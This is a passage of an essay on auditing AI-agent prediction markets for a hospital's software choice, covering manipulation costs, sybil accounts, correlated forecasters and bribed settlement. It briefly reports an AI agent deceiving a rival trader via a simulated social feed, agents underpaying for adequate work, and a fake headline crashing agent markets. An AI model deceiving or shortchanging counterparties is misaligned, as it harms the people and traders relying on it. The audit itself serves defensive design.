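Simulated traders follow fixed formulas, but AI agents may respond to a rule in ways its designer did not expect. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a testbed in which language models make the decisions and researchers change the rules. The agents trade work instead of forecasts. Each one posts tasks, bids for other agents' tasks and judges the results. A contractor is guaranteed half its bid, and the agent that posted the task decides whether to pay the rest.

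The testbed measures surplus, which is the value of the finished work minus the cost of computing. It measures how unequally wealth and trade are spread using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. It also measures whether a few pairs of agents do most of the trading.

The researchers ran 25 agents, using five different models, for 24 rounds. Surplus per completed task was 1.58 times as high as when agents did their own tasks, and wealth was more evenly distributed, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42. But agents underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Telling agents which model they were dealing with made them trade mostly with agents that used the same model, without improving quality or wealth. Replacing poor agents six times as fast reduced both quality and wealth.

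Each contract covered ten tasks, because with single-task contracts the agents spent more on deciding than they could gain. The hospital has the same problem when correcting a price earns half a unit. All the agents began with equal money, so these results don't show how much richer participants would affect the market. A designer could test this by giving one agent 30% of the money in the same testbed.

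### An audit of the hospital market

Suppose 50 accounts with 60 units each want to trade. Model A leads model B by 0.70 to 0.62, b is 100, and the network deploys the leader and refunds bets on the other model.

The audit first identifies who gains from each decision. B's supplier would earn 5,000 units from the contract, A's supplier would earn 1,000, and a manager who recommended A might get a bonus of 50. The network should stop if it cannot put an upper limit on a trader's stake, because the next step compares that stake with the cost of changing the decision.

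The cheapest way to get B deployed is to bet against A. Pushing A's price down to 0.62 takes 12 units, which the network refunds if the push succeeds. Reversing the push takes 24 units and earns about 1.4 units on average. The network should not rely on a market if an attack costs less than the attacker's stake in the outcome, unless it can name traders with the money, time and motive to reverse the attack, and this design fails that test.

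Next, the network measures each true owner's share of the capital. No account holds more than 2%, but payment records show that B's supplier funded 15 accounts that together hold 30%. According to Gizmodo's *Polymarket Says the Four Whales Betting Big on Trump...*, Polymarket needed an investigation to find that four large accounts backing Donald Trump belonged to one person. By the formula above, a 21% share is enough to close the gap between A and B, so a 30% share should also stop deployment.

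The fourth step is to estimate the number of independent forecasters. The network can give every participant the same past questions and measure how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose 30 accounts, including the supplier's, run copies of one model whose errors have a correlation of 0.70, and the other 20 belong to staff with independent views. The 50 accounts are then equivalent to 3.8 independent forecasters. If one forecaster is typically wrong by 0.15, each price is typically wrong by 0.08 and the gap between the two prices by 0.11. The network should stop when this error is larger than the gap, as it is here. Begin and colleagues recommend that exchanges monitor the equivalent number of independent forecasters and consider making traders disclose their models, though their formula only approximates how a market weighs opinions.

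The fifth step is to compare the cost of corrupting settlement with the gain from it. Suppose three doctors judge whether B met its target, and each would demand 1,000 units to lie. Bribing two of them would cost 2,000, well below the 5,000 the supplier would gain, so the design fails again. With 13 doctors, the supplier would have to bribe seven, which would cost 7,000 units, more than it would gain. The network must also estimate the cost of alternatives to bribery, such as changing the data.

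US regulators ask for a similar check. According to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reminded exchanges in March 2026 to list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, and warned that the risk is higher when one person or a small group controls the outcome. The hospital's contract has this weakness if B's supplier can update the software during the quarter.

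Finally, the network runs practice markets with a simulated whale. Suppose its purchasing committee has picked the better software 75% of the time. The market does so in 84% of practice rounds without a whale, but in only 66% when a whale with 30% of the money backs the worse option. The network should not replace the committee with this market, because the market does worse under attack. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 84% to 74% would require about 260 rounds with a whale and 260 without, so AI agents would have to play most of them.

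The choice of agents affects the result. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tested a market rule on ten GPT-5.2 agents, after dropping cautious ones that rarely traded. A hospital that dropped cautious agents from its own test would overestimate how quickly its traders correct errors. It should also test attacks that use information instead of money. Wang and Saxena found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) that a single fake headline crashed a simulated market in every run with 400 agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an agent that learned to mislead a rival trader by posting on a simulated social feed, raising its own profit by about 50%.

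### How one repair changes the other results

After each repair, the network has to repeat the whole audit:

| Design | Money needed to put B ahead | Largest owner's share | Independent forecasters | Network's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 30% | 3.8 | 69 |
| b raised to 1,000 | 121 | 30% | 3.8 | 693 |
| Limit of 60 units per owner | 12 | 3% | 6.4 | 69 |
| 5% chance for the trailing model, scaled payments | 243 | 30% | 3.8 | 1,386 |
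| b at 1,000 and the limit per owner | 121, from three owners | 3% | 6.4 | 693 |

More liquidity makes the attack ten times as large, but the attacker still gets a refund. The added liquidity also puts more money at stake on the verdict, which increases the reward for corrupting settlement. The limit per owner removes 14 of the supplier's accounts, which makes the remaining forecasters more independent. But it doesn't prevent the attack when b is 100, because 12 units is well within the limit.

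With the lottery, the attack is no longer free, but the attacker loses only 1.4 units on average. The 243 units are mostly a deposit, needed because the attacker's bets against A now count at 20 times their stakes if the network draws A. People who bet on a false verdict about a model that is unlikely to be drawn would also win 20 times as much.

Combining higher liquidity with the limit works better, because the supplier would need two accomplices. The limit also restrains the engineer who has tested B, whose 60 units would raise B's price only from 0.62 to 0.64.

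Real markets give a rough idea of how much such limits reduce accuracy. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* compares forecasts of the 2024 US presidential race over its final month. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, had an average squared error of 0.219, while four markets without that cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185. But this was a single election, and because Trump won, any market that rated his chances higher was bound to score better. In the two battleground states that PredictIt covered, its error was 0.193, compared with 0.182 for Kalshi.

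Even the combined design fails the fourth step. With 6.4 independent forecasters, the typical error in the gap between the prices is 0.084, still larger than the gap of 0.08. If the remaining agents all used different models, with a correlation of 0.40, the number of independent forecasters would rise to 9.8 and the typical error would fall to 0.068, so the design would narrowly pass.

### Warning signs in a running market

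Once trading begins, the network can watch for signs of capture, but each has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| One owner's bets move B's price away from an independent forecast | The owner did research that the forecaster lacks |
| A new account makes a few well-timed bets and then goes silent | An engineer joined to trade on the one thing they knew |
| Many accounts buy B at the same moment | They read the same accurate report |
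| A supplier bets on its rival's model | The supplier is insuring itself against losing the contract |
| One owner's accounts buy and sell the same shares | The owner's agents reached different conclusions |
| Patient records change just before settlement | Staff are catching up on paperwork |

The 2024 election showed that early signs of manipulation can be misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* reports that until early October, the forecasting site Metaculus had stayed about four points more favourable to the Democrats than Polymarket. Then the French trader bet millions on Polymarket. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation was the likely cause of the shift that followed, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known.

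In *Guessing Games*, Sethi describes an example of the second sign. Someone opened a Polymarket account about two weeks before the US raid that removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The trader bet only on Venezuela, turned $32,000 into a profit of over $400,000 and then stopped trading. Many observers suspected inside information. Such a trader may have broken the law, but trading on inside information makes a price more accurate, so it is not capture.

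Accounts that buy together may also be improving the price, as the AI traders with accurate information did in the simulation by Ross and colleagues. In experiments by the US Federal Reserve, AI agents herded less than people did. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied standard herding measures to AI agents in live markets, so the hospital has no normal level to compare its figures with.

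Traders with a stake in the outcome can also bet against the result they want. On PredictIt in 2016, people who had donated to Hillary Clinton bet more heavily on Trump than similar traders did, apparently to hedge against her losing.

A trader can make a price look better supported than it is by trading with themselves. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 600 Polymarket markets and found that such trades made up at least 1% of trading in the typical market and 22% in the worst. The true shares are probably higher, because the method misses schemes that involve several accounts.

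Software can flag accounts whose bets on a market are unusual in size, timing, profit and one-sidedness all at once, according to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026). But profit is known only after the market settles, which is too late to protect the hospital's decision. No statistical method can establish whether a particular trader had secret information, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). A flag therefore justifies questioning a trader but isn't enough to justify punishment. Polymarket investigated dozens of bets on the 2026 midterm elections and referred at least two cases to its regulator, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026).

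### When prices should only advise

The network should leave the final decision to a person if the design fails a step of the audit and the network cannot fix the problem, or if a wrong choice would be hard to reverse. It should do the same when few people trade. Kalshi opened markets on 24 races for the House of Representatives six days before the 2024 election, and they attracted only $236,000 in total. Their average squared error was 0.241, compared with 0.192 for a forecasting model based on polls. On Senate races, which drew over 40 times as much money, Kalshi did slightly better than the same model. The House sample is too small to prove that low trading caused the larger error, but the hospital's market would have far less trading.

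Close contests also need a person to decide them, because they cost the least to reverse and are the most likely to reflect forecasting errors. With b at 1,000 and a limit of 60 units per owner, reversing a lead of 0.70 to 0.62 takes three people, while reversing one of 0.90 to 0.50 takes ten. The network could follow the prices when the lead is wide and leave all other decisions to a manager. A supplier could still narrow a wide lead enough to send the decision to the manager, but would then have to persuade the manager as well.

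Treating the price as advisory does little by itself to discourage manipulation. If the manager followed the price nine times out of ten, a false lead for B would still be worth 4,500 units to B's supplier, instead of 5,000. The manager needs evidence from outside the market, such as an independent forecast, and should ask the largest buyers to explain their bets. The engineer could share the results of testing B on last winter's admissions, while someone betting for the supplier might have no evidence to offer.

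A human decision also brings back selection bias, because traders must guess what the manager knows and how it will affect the choice. The manager can reduce this bias by publishing the relevant evidence before trading opens and by explaining in advance what would justify overruling the price.
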